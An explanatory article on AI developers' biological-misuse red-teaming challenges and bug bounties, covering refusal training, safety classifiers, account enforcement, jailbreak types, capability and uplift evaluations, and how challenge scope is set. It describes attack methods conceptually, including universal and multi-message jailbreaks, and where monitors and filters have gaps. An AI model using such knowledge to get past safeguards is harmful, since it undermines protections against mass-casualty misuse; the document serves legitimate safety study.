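# Biological-misuse red-teaming challenges: why AI developers scope them by domain and how the findings change safeguards

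## What is a biological-misuse red-teaming challenge?

A biological-misuse red-teaming challenge is an exercise in which an AI developer invites outsiders to try to break its model's protections against biological harm. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The developer writes a fixed set of dangerous questions that the model should never answer, sets the rules of the attack, and usually pays anyone who gets the model to answer them. The main examples come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies now run programmes with no end date. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a full success, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000.

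These programmes are modelled on the bug bounty, the software industry's practice of paying outsiders who report security flaws, but they target weaknesses in how a model behaves. NDTV drew this distinction when OpenAI raised its reward in July 2026. Anthropic handles software flaws separately, so a participant who finds a misconfigured server has to report it through another channel, under another policy.

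### How developers protect a deployed model

A language model learns biology from its training text, but this first stage of training does not teach it to withhold any of that knowledge. Developers add restrictions afterwards, in several layers that are together called safeguards.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests or to answer them in a safe form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model of September 2026, describes training on a mixture of real and invented conversations, with some of the invented ones built from threat scenarios. The training has to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones precisely, because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge is useful to both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker. A model that declines too many legitimate requests, a problem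 called overrefusal, is of little use to the laboratory. OpenAI also trained Astra on a second, stricter boundary, which it can switch on in high-risk situations.

Safety filters are classifiers or monitors, separate from the model, that read the user's prompts or the model's answers and can block them. OpenAI's filter works in two steps. A fast classifier scans every conversation and checks only whether the topic is sensitive. If it is, a slower reasoning model classifies the answer using a written scheme of threats and blocks it if it belongs in a high-risk category. For some uses, OpenAI also monitors the numerical activity inside the main model as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the answer stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks it. When Anthropic (2025) opened an earlier round of testing, it explained that its filters,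 called Constitutional Classifiers, follow a list of principles about what content Claude may and may not produce.

OpenAI trains the model and the filters separately, so that an attack that beats one is less likely to beat the other. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how differently the two can perform. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, examined this later OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. One test covered requests about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. An early version of the model with the biological filters switched off refused only 2.1% of these requests, so anyone who got past the filters would have met very little resistance from the model. Versions with the full production safeguards refused all of them because of the filters. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all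 of them even with the filters off.

Account enforcement applies to users rather than single messages. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may subject it to closer automated review and sometimes human review. It can then move the user to stricter settings, cut off the most advanced biological functions, or suspend or ban the account. Anthropic disclosed five biological cases in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the users, who were working scientists, and used what it learned to update its safeguards, but acknowledged that it could not assert that they had meant harm. OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme for researchers with a legitimate need, which gives vetted organisations answers that the filters would withhold from the public, under continued monitoring.

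OpenAI describes its overall approach in similar terms, as refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and detection and disruption of misuse after it occurs. A challenge mostly tests the refusals and classifiers.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets around a model's safeguards, so that the model gives help its developer wants it to withhold. A narrow jailbreak depends on the details of one question or context and fails on others. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests without the attacker having to redesign it for each one.

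Developers pay for universal jailbreaks because of how they expect a biological attack to unfold. OpenAI assumes that an untrained person trying to turn a known pathogen into a weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems at several stages. The company therefore worries less about one leaked answer than about a jailbreak that keeps working. OpenAI also says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and its stated aim is to make finding one take an attacker considerable time and effort.

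Developers use the word "jailbreak" for two different things, and their figures are hard to interpret without knowing which they mean. The first is getting past the model with its filters off. OpenAI tested this with a fixed set of attack prompts for the most severe biological requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, resisted 10.3% of them, and Astra resisted 98.2%. Automated attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier models, so a low score for Sol was expected. The second is getting past the model and its filters together, which is harder and is what participants must do in a challenge against the deployed product.

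### Four activities that answer different questions

Capability evaluations, uplift studies, safeguard red teaming and bug bounties often appear in the same safety document, and readers easily mistake the result of one for that of another.

A capability evaluation measures what a model is able to do, typically by setting it difficult questions and comparing its score with that of human experts. On 322 SecureBio questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the experts averaged 22.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. Safeguards can make a model seem less capable than it is, because a refusal looks like a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as a success, which raises Astra's score to 63.11% and gives a cautious upper bound. On a test of hands-on laboratory know-how, the same correction raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative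 threshold. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the count. It also tests a "helpful-only" model, a version without refusal training and, in this case, without biological filters.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give the same task to one group that has the model and another that has only ordinary resources such as the internet. The uplift is the difference in how well the groups do. A model may show great knowledge on question tests and still be of limited help to a novice who doesn't know which question to ask or lacks the manual skill to act on the answer. OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution, largely because of its results on question tests, but says that further uplift studies in real laboratories may change that conclusion.

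Safeguard red-teamers assume that a model has dangerous knowledge and try to get past the safeguards around it. OpenAI had four private organisations attack Astra's safeguards in this way. They had grey-box access, meaning that they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which an ordinary user cannot. OpenAI's own red-teamers saw more, including the model's private reasoning and the internal policies that the safeguards enforce. Outside testers give OpenAI the full record of an attack so that it can reproduce the attack and fix the weakness. Safeguard red teaming does not measure the model's capability. A model with no knowledge of virology would pass, so a good result means little until someone has also measured capability.

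In a bug bounty, the developer invites a wider group of people to test whether the protections hold and pays for what they find. Most biological-misuse challenges are bounties with an unusually narrow task. Anthropic's separate cybersecurity programme has quite different terms. Researchers can submit potential jailbreaks they discover in the company's Claude Fable 5 model, and under a draft scale Anthropic would grade each by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The number of tasks is only one of four criteria there, whereas in the biological programmes it determines who gets the full reward.

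### One participant's route through OpenAI's programme

Security researchers apply to OpenAI's standing programme with a short form that gives their name, affiliation and experience. In 2025, applicants also had to write a 150-word plan. OpenAI reviews applications as they arrive, and in earlier rounds it also invited biology red-teamers it already trusted. Applicants must have a ChatGPT account. Those selected sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive access to the bounty platform.

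OpenAI's current announcement describes her task only as a predefined biosafety challenge, but the terms of the previous round give more detail. The standing programme grew out of that round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), in which participants had to find one prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions. OpenAI's public pages give the number and subject of the questions but not their wording. Participants had to start from a clean chat, a new conversation with no earlier messages that might have made the model more likely to comply. The attempt also had to succeed "without prompting moderation", which on a plain reading means that an answer does not count if it triggers the filters.

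OpenAI checks accounts for this sort of persistent probing, and an ordinary user could lose their account for it. A participant in the programme instead reports what works, and OpenAI decides whether it qualifies. A universal jailbreak earns $50,000. If a prompt gets answers to only some of the questions, OpenAI may choose to pay a smaller sum, but the announcement sets no minimum.

### How the practice grew

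The narrow task and the prize money are both recent. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic published a broad exercise in which crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, tried to make language models produce anything harmful, from insults to advice on crime. Crowdworkers can recognise an insult, but few could judge whether a laboratory procedure would work. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had biosecurity specialists probe their models, mainly to learn what information the models could provide. That work was closer to capability evaluation than to a test of safeguards.

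In August 2024, Anthropic turned to testing its safeguards, offering a bounty of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks. It ran the programme with HackerOne, which manages bug bounties for other firms, and participants attacked filters that Anthropic had not yet released. In February 2025, it put a version of the filters online for about a week and let anyone try to get past them to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The next round, in May 2025, was again by invitation. It closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme centred on Claude Opus 4.

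OpenAI's series began that summer with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which targeted ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the format for the company's next main model. The GPT-5.5 round of April 2026 covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI application for programmers.

| Date | Developer | Model | Task | Access | Top reward |
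|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with unreleased filters | One jailbreak for ten forbidden questions | Invitation, through HackerOne | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic (public demo) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters | Eight questions on chemical weapons | Open to anyone | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased filters | Universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics | Invitation, with applications open | $25,000 |
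| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | One prompt for ten biological and chemical questions, from a clean chat | Application or invitation; non-disclosure agreement | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | Application or invitation; non-disclosure agreement | $25,000 |
| Standing (terms of March 2026) | Anthropic | Newest model with its live filters | Universal jailbreak that yields detailed answers to a set of biological questions | Application; HackerOne; non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
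| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | One prompt for five biological questions, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation | Application or invitation; non-disclosure agreement | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| Standing, from July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 "and going forward" | Universal jailbreak of a predefined biosafety challenge | Application; non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |

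The subject has narrowed over these two years. Anthropic's May 2025 round also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's first two rounds mixed chemistry with biology, but both companies now ask only about biology. Between the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, OpenAI also cut the number of questions from ten to five and dropped a $10,000 prize for the first team to get every question answered using several different prompts. Apart from discretionary awards, it now pays only for a single prompt that works on the whole set.

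Anthropic's challenge covers its newest models, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI's does. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy that reflects the filters and model live on its most advanced system, so the scope changes with each release. OpenAI's July announcement made GPT-5.6 the only model in scope after 27 July 2026, and the company has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The announcement's phrase "going forward" suggests that such successors join the programme. However, OpenAI promised scope updates to participating researchers but not to the public, so perhaps only people who have signed the non-disclosure agreement know the current list.

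Google's AI bug bounty of October 2025 instead pays for security flaws in the company's AI products. It excludes problems with content, such as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A jailbreak that gets forbidden biological information from Google's Gemini models is also a problem with content, so it would probably not qualify. The bounty offers up to $20,000 for the most dangerous exploits, according to Android Authority's *Google's ready to pay up to $20,000 if you can break Gemini* (2025), while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives a maximum of $30,000 for outstanding reports.

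## Why do developers single out biology, and viruses in particular?

Developers single out biology because they expect a biological attack to be among the worst things anyone could do with a language model's help, and because models now do well on written tests of the knowledge such an attack would require. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards on any model that may have this ability, and a challenge is one way to check whether they work. The argument is weakest where developers infer from good test scores that a novice with the model could achieve more in a real laboratory.

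### How bad the worst case could be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs when a model needs stronger protection, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability area most closely if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe. It must also be new, meaning that the same attacker could not have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. And it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

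OpenAI applies these criteria to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a second list, for risks that do not yet meet all five criteria. If a model showed dangerous ability there, OpenAI would consult the US government as it strengthened its safeguards, partly because classified information is difficult to handle.

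The largest number of deaths in OpenAI's framework appears under biology. OpenAI considers what would happen if more people could create a new agent as dangerous as those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top class, which combine high mortality with easy transmission. It expects that such an agent could kill millions and that society would have few defences against it. Viruses are a particular worry mainly because a contagious one can keep spreading after the attacker stops acting, and nobody can recall it. OpenAI's most detailed attack scenario, which it also uses to test its safeguards, involves a known respiratory virus.

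The same concern explains why OpenAI applies the results of its biological tests to chemistry as well. The company builds safeguards against both kinds of weapon, but it uses only biological tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold for the combined category, because biological threats could do more harm. It doesn't elaborate, but the likely reason is contagion, since a chemical agent does not multiply in its victims. But if a model became much better at chemistry than at biology, these tests could miss it.

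OpenAI fears catastrophic attacks in both biology and cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra has reached the company's highest risk level in cybersecurity but only the second-highest in biology. But defenders gain more from cybersecurity skills. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's predecessors, OpenAI judges that broad access to dual-use cybersecurity skills is a net benefit for now, since its tests suggested that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-protected systems on their own. A software company can often repair a flaw and send the repair to its users within days, while making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. OpenAI therefore chose a more restrictive default for biology, described in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). The model gives the public high-level explanations that are useful to an expert but withholds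 the step-by-step detail that a novice would need.

### The capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the person could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because the baseline is 2021, a model can count as High even if a competitor's model, or one whose weights are public, already gives the same help.

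A model counts as Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also counts as Critical if it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention, once someone has connected it to the necessary equipment.

OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, so someone has to test them. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so its definitions of High and Critical may change.

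Anthropic's policy has similarly narrowed. Its original CBRN threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background. Its present thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

OpenAI has never claimed proof that a model meets the High definition. It first applied the label in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across it. Its first biological-misuse challenge, which targeted ChatGPT agent, also opened in July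 2025.

OpenAI has since applied the High label to cheaper models. When it released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, it treated all three models as High in biology, including the two smaller and faster ones, which had not happened before in any risk area. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that answers more questions for approved organisations, and again gave it a High rating, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

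### Laboratory know-how as the bottleneck

The case for the High label depends on OpenAI's hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for novices today is learning to work in a laboratory, especially gaining tacit knowledge and learning to troubleshoot. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as how healthy cells look under a microscope. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed. A person with an experienced colleague can ask for help with both, and a language model might provide that help instead.

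OpenAI measures this ability with four written tests and sets an indicative threshold for each based on how human experts performed. The table shows the highest score any GPT-5.6 model reached.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350, some with images | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 on errors in published procedures | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates | 43.5% |
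| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 on unpublished procedures | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates | 48.0% |

The models passed three of the four tests, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the family, scored lower on TroubleshootingBench than the older GPT-5.5, perhaps by chance. The virology test is the only passed test that OpenAI does not suspect of being saturated, so it provides much of the useful evidence. The models failed ProtocolQA, but OpenAI put the median expert's score on that test at 42% in 2025, so Sol still did about as well as a typical scientist with a doctorate.

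Refusals also distort the results, and comparing GPT-Rosalind-6 with GPT-6 Astra helps show by how much. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra and no extra training, and that OpenAI changed only what the model may answer and who may use it. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, or 90% after correction. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3% before any correction. The underlying ability of both is therefore probably close to the 80% threshold, between Astra's raw and corrected scores.

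The Critical level has its own tests because the obstacle there is thought to be designing something new. OpenAI had Astra predict the results of experiments on proteins and viruses, mostly using unpublished data. Both Astra and a helpful-only version fell short of all four indicative thresholds, but these thresholds are preliminary. OpenAI set those for the three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it says setting them is difficult.

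### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology questions come from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists with doctorates, along with some doctoral candidates, wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

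Under this marking, someone who guessed at random whether each statement was true would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 attempts, and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000. Such severe marking helps explain why SecureBio's 36 virology experts averaged only 22.1%. An expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up to 31% for its threshold.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% when OpenAI ran the test. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of Sol and a helpful-only version, with the biological filters off, and its strongest configuration scored 53.5%. A two-point gap between different versions of a model means little. Both scores are about two and a half times the experts' average.

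Comparisons across companies and years are less reliable, because the questions and conditions change. OpenAI used 350 questions for Sol and 322 for Astra. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another recent language model, describes a benchmark of 279 questions. Beam's developers left out the 172 that need an image and tested the model on the other 107, on which the experts averaged 21.1%. In July 2025, OpenAI reported an average human score of 40% on its 350 virology questions, nearly double the present figure. Stricter marking may explain the drop. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI also lowered Astra's score on another SecureBio test, World-Class Bio, from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not.

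The virology test also excludes explicitly hazardous material, so Beam's developers treat it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more directly relevant to weapons, since it covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in them. Astra set a new record on the virology test but did no better than its predecessor, Sol, on the pathogen test, scoring 65.9% to Sol's 66.5%.

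No written test can show whether a person would succeed with the model's help, partly because an expert has already worded the questions, supplied the relevant details and listed the possible answers. A novice would have to ask the right questions without that help, notice when something had gone wrong, and judge whether the model's reply was right.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

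In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether help from AI models improves novices' performance in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so these filters could not have blocked the first group's requests.

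Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. For each task they received a goal but no written procedure, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

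Four participants with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. This one-person difference could easily be due to chance.

However, the trial had only nine successes in total, so it is good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a modest one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the work proved much harder than they or their advisers had expected. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

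The more detailed measures mostly favour the group with models. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with models.

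The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a slight disadvantage. They chose this analysis after the main result came in, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered measure.

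Records of how people used the models show some of the reasons for the small effect. The models could explain cell culture step by step, but in a DNA assembly task they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and participants could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to move one's hands. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% never uploaded an image. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have been useful.

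The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain their own materials, equip a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, so a real attacker would face obstacles that they did not. But the models date from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer of the errors that held participants back. More skilled users might also get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the study's design.

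### Is the risk overstated?

A sceptic can agree with developers about how severe biological misuse could be and still think they exaggerate what their models add. On this view, the main obstacles are hands-on skill, equipment and materials, and better answers to written questions do little to remove them. The laboratory trial is the best evidence for this view, and some of OpenAI's own evidence also supports it.

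In 2025 OpenAI asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They concluded that inexperienced users would still need practical skill and critical judgement. They also thought the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI acknowledges that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

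The same experts were more worried about people who already had some training. They expected the model to help graduate students and researchers moving into a new field the most, since these people have the laboratory experience and judgement that novices lack, and the model could reduce days of reading to minutes. SecureBio similarly concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with limited computing experience. A trial with novices cannot detect how much a model helps trained people. OpenAI's High threshold doesn't mention such help, although the company's analysis of likely attackers does include experts who want to make or modify a known threat. The users in Anthropic's five suspected cases were also working scientists.

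OpenAI's reply to the sceptics, in June 2025, was that it did not consider it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough. In the same statement, it conceded that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how an attack would unfold and cannot definitively predict misuse.

The reply is strong because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Restricting a harmless model deprives some scientists of useful answers until OpenAI loosens the restriction or gives them trusted access, while releasing a dangerous model without protection may do permanent damage. By this reasoning, even the modest estimate from the laboratory trial matters. A very small chance of success multiplied by 1.4 is still very small, but the increase may be worth preventing when an attack could kill millions of people.

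Precaution helps much less in deciding how strict the safeguards should be, or what evidence would justify relaxing them. OpenAI has not said publicly what laboratory study result would be enough to change its High rating. A null result from a trial with mid-2025 models cannot settle the matter, because each new model gives the company reason to think the last trial is out of date. A sceptic could fairly object that, without a stated test, the High rating is hard to remove.

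## How is the scope of a challenge set?

A developer scopes a biological-misuse challenge by working backwards from the attacks it fears most. It decides who might attack, what they would try to do and where they would get stuck without help. It then forbids the model to give that help and writes test questions whose answers would provide it. The remaining rules define what counts as a success, and each excludes some attacks a real adversary could use.

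### From threat model to test question

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, how they would do it and what obstacles they would face. OpenAI's starts with the attacker, and in September 2026 the company listed lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents, because the obstacles may differ between them. For example, a state programme already employs virologists, so basic laboratory advice would help it little, while a lone novice may have nobody else to ask.

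The next step is to work out the attacker's pathway. OpenAI writes a scenario and divides it into the stages of what it calls a "weaponization lifecycle". In July 2026 OpenAI described one detailed scenario, in which an attacker tries to acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and said that external experts had validated the framework. It covered other pathogens and means of attack in less depth. By September it had three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. Questions drawn from only one scenario could miss help from a model that is useful only with another pathogen.

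Each pathway has bottlenecks, stages at which an attacker would probably fail without help. OpenAI considers hands-on laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting, the most likely bottleneck for novices. Anthropic came to a similar view after consulting biosecurity specialists from SecureBio, Deloitte and elsewhere. According to its report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), making such weapons takes knowledge and skill, the work often fails, and one or more steps are frequently bottlenecks.

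A threat taxonomy turns these bottlenecks into categories of forbidden help that a filter can detect. OpenAI gives three broad examples of dual-use help that it withholds from the public: troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. Anthropic sorts uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, possibly permissible but relevant to its threat models, and clearly permissible. It then generates artificial conversations for each group to train its filters.

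The test questions come last, and the public knows least about them. Anthropic says only that its bounty uses a set of test queries related to its threat model, and OpenAI has not explained how it writes its questions. A good question probably has to fall well inside a forbidden category, so that nobody mistakes a permitted answer for a jailbreak. It also has to be specific enough for an expert to tell whether the answer would help an attacker.

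| Step | What the developer decides | Example from OpenAI's public documents |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who might attack | A novice with a basic technical background |
| Pathway | What the attacker tries to do | Acquire or modify a known respiratory virus |
| Bottleneck | Where the attacker gets stuck | Troubleshooting laboratory work |
| Forbidden category | What the model must withhold | Help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment |
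| Test question | What a participant must get answered | Not published |

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a taxonomy by independent researchers, divides AI-enabled biological threats into 10 categories and 22 techniques, arranged in a grid of AI capabilities and attack stages. It defines each technique and lists possible countermeasures, and one of its intended uses is designing red-teaming scenarios. If each question in a challenge tested one technique, five questions would cover at most five of the 22. OpenAI may have good reason to keep its own coverage private, since a list of what it tests would show attackers what it doesn't test.

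### Scenarios for a more dangerous model

OpenAI is following the same steps for models that might one day reach Critical, the higher of its two capability thresholds. It wrote four scenarios involving novel threats and revised them with feedback from independent experts. It has not published the scenarios because they may be information hazards (true information whose spread could help someone cause harm), but it has shared them with selected outside organisations. This work led to six proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous ones and let OpenAI test its safeguards.

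When red-teamers attempted the six tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts (a measure called recall), so about one in 15 got through. OpenAI calls the figure early and hasn't published the tasks, the number of prompts or what made a prompt "key".

The risk implied by the figure depends on how the misses were distributed. If a task requires three key prompts and the safeguards miss each one independently 6.5% of the time, an attacker would get all three through about once in 3,600 attempts. But if most of the misses came from one jailbreak, an attacker who knew it might complete a whole task. Overall recall is the same in both cases, so OpenAI also needs to know whether any single method works repeatedly.

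The bottlenecks are also changing. In July, OpenAI named the design of new pathogens as an important bottleneck at the Critical level. It later held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, which helped it define five such bottlenecks: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. OpenAI uses this list to decide which evaluations it needs. A challenge for a Critical model would therefore have to cover much more than laboratory troubleshooting.

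### Why one jailbreak has to work on every question

The universal criterion follows from the expectation that a real attacker would need repeated, tailored help. OpenAI expects frequent refusals and bans to slow such an attacker. Anthropic reached the same view after consulting experts, who suggested that models would contribute to these weapons mostly by helping with long processes over many interactions. Its strongest safeguards are therefore not meant to stop someone extracting a single commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, although they often do.

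Anthropic also cares about how well a jailbroken model works. Its red-teamers found that some jailbreaks make the model much less capable, and poor advice is unlikely to help an attacker. A set of detailed questions tests for this because participants have to get useful answers, not just compliant ones.

This reasoning is more convincing if an attacker needs many separate pieces of help. Someone who has to ask for help dozens of times gains little from a jailbreak that works once, and every search for a new one gives the developer another chance to notice and ban the account. But if an attacker is stuck at only one step, a narrow jailbreak for that step could be enough. Anthropic treats how long an attacker would need access to a model as one of the uncertainties in its threat models, and neither company has published an estimate of how many answers an attacker would need.

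The universal criterion therefore suits the threat from novices better than the threat from trained people. A graduate student who can already grow cells and recognise a failed experiment might need help with only one unfamiliar technique. OpenAI includes experts in its threat model, but its challenge would give at most a discretionary award for a jailbreak that helps such a person with a single problem.

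### A clean chat, no moderation and one product

The clean-chat rule excludes attacks that depend on earlier messages, such as a long discussion that gradually moves from harmless topics to forbidden ones. OpenAI has not published a reason for the rule, but an obvious benefit is that a reviewer can check an attack by pasting the prompt into a new chat. The disadvantage is that OpenAI expects real attackers to probe its models persistently, and they can do so over many messages in one conversation. OpenAI tests multi-message attacks separately, with automated attackers that change their strategy in response to the model's answers.

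The second round, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), added a rule that excludes a jailbreak if it triggers moderation, even if it gets an answer. This rule makes sense if attackers who trigger moderation soon lose their accounts, but less sense if they can easily open new ones.

OpenAI does not define "moderation" in its public rules. The term probably means a block or a warning. If the fast check of a conversation's topic also counted, only jailbreaks that completely disguised the subject could win.

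OpenAI has also limited rounds to one model and, in one case, to one product surface, the application through which people use the model. The April 2026 round covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, so jailbreaks of the same model in ChatGPT were out of scope. Narrowing the scope this way gives participants the same target and lets OpenAI trace a successful jailbreak to one set of safeguards. But because OpenAI applies different enforcement thresholds and practices on different surfaces, a failure to break GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop is only indirect evidence of how well it would resist jailbreaks elsewhere. OpenAI gave no public reason for choosing Codex Desktop.

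Even naming the model can leave the scope unclear. When OpenAI made its programme permanent in July 2026, it announced that GPT-5.6 was in scope, but didn't name a surface or say which of the three GPT-5.6 models it meant. OpenAI monitors the internal activity of the two larger models, Sol and Terra, for signs of harmful text, but not that of Luna, the smallest. A jailbreak that works on Luna might therefore fail on Sol.

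Anthropic has taken a broader approach. In May 2025 it reported that its bounty was not tied to any one of the environments in which customers use its models, and that its real-time filters were consistent across them. If the filters are in fact the same, a jailbreak found in one environment is better evidence about the others than it would be if they differed.

### Ten questions or five

OpenAI has not published a reason for going from ten questions on biology and chemistry in 2025 to five on biology alone in April 2026. It may have dropped chemistry because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The announcement of its standing programme doesn't specify a number of questions.

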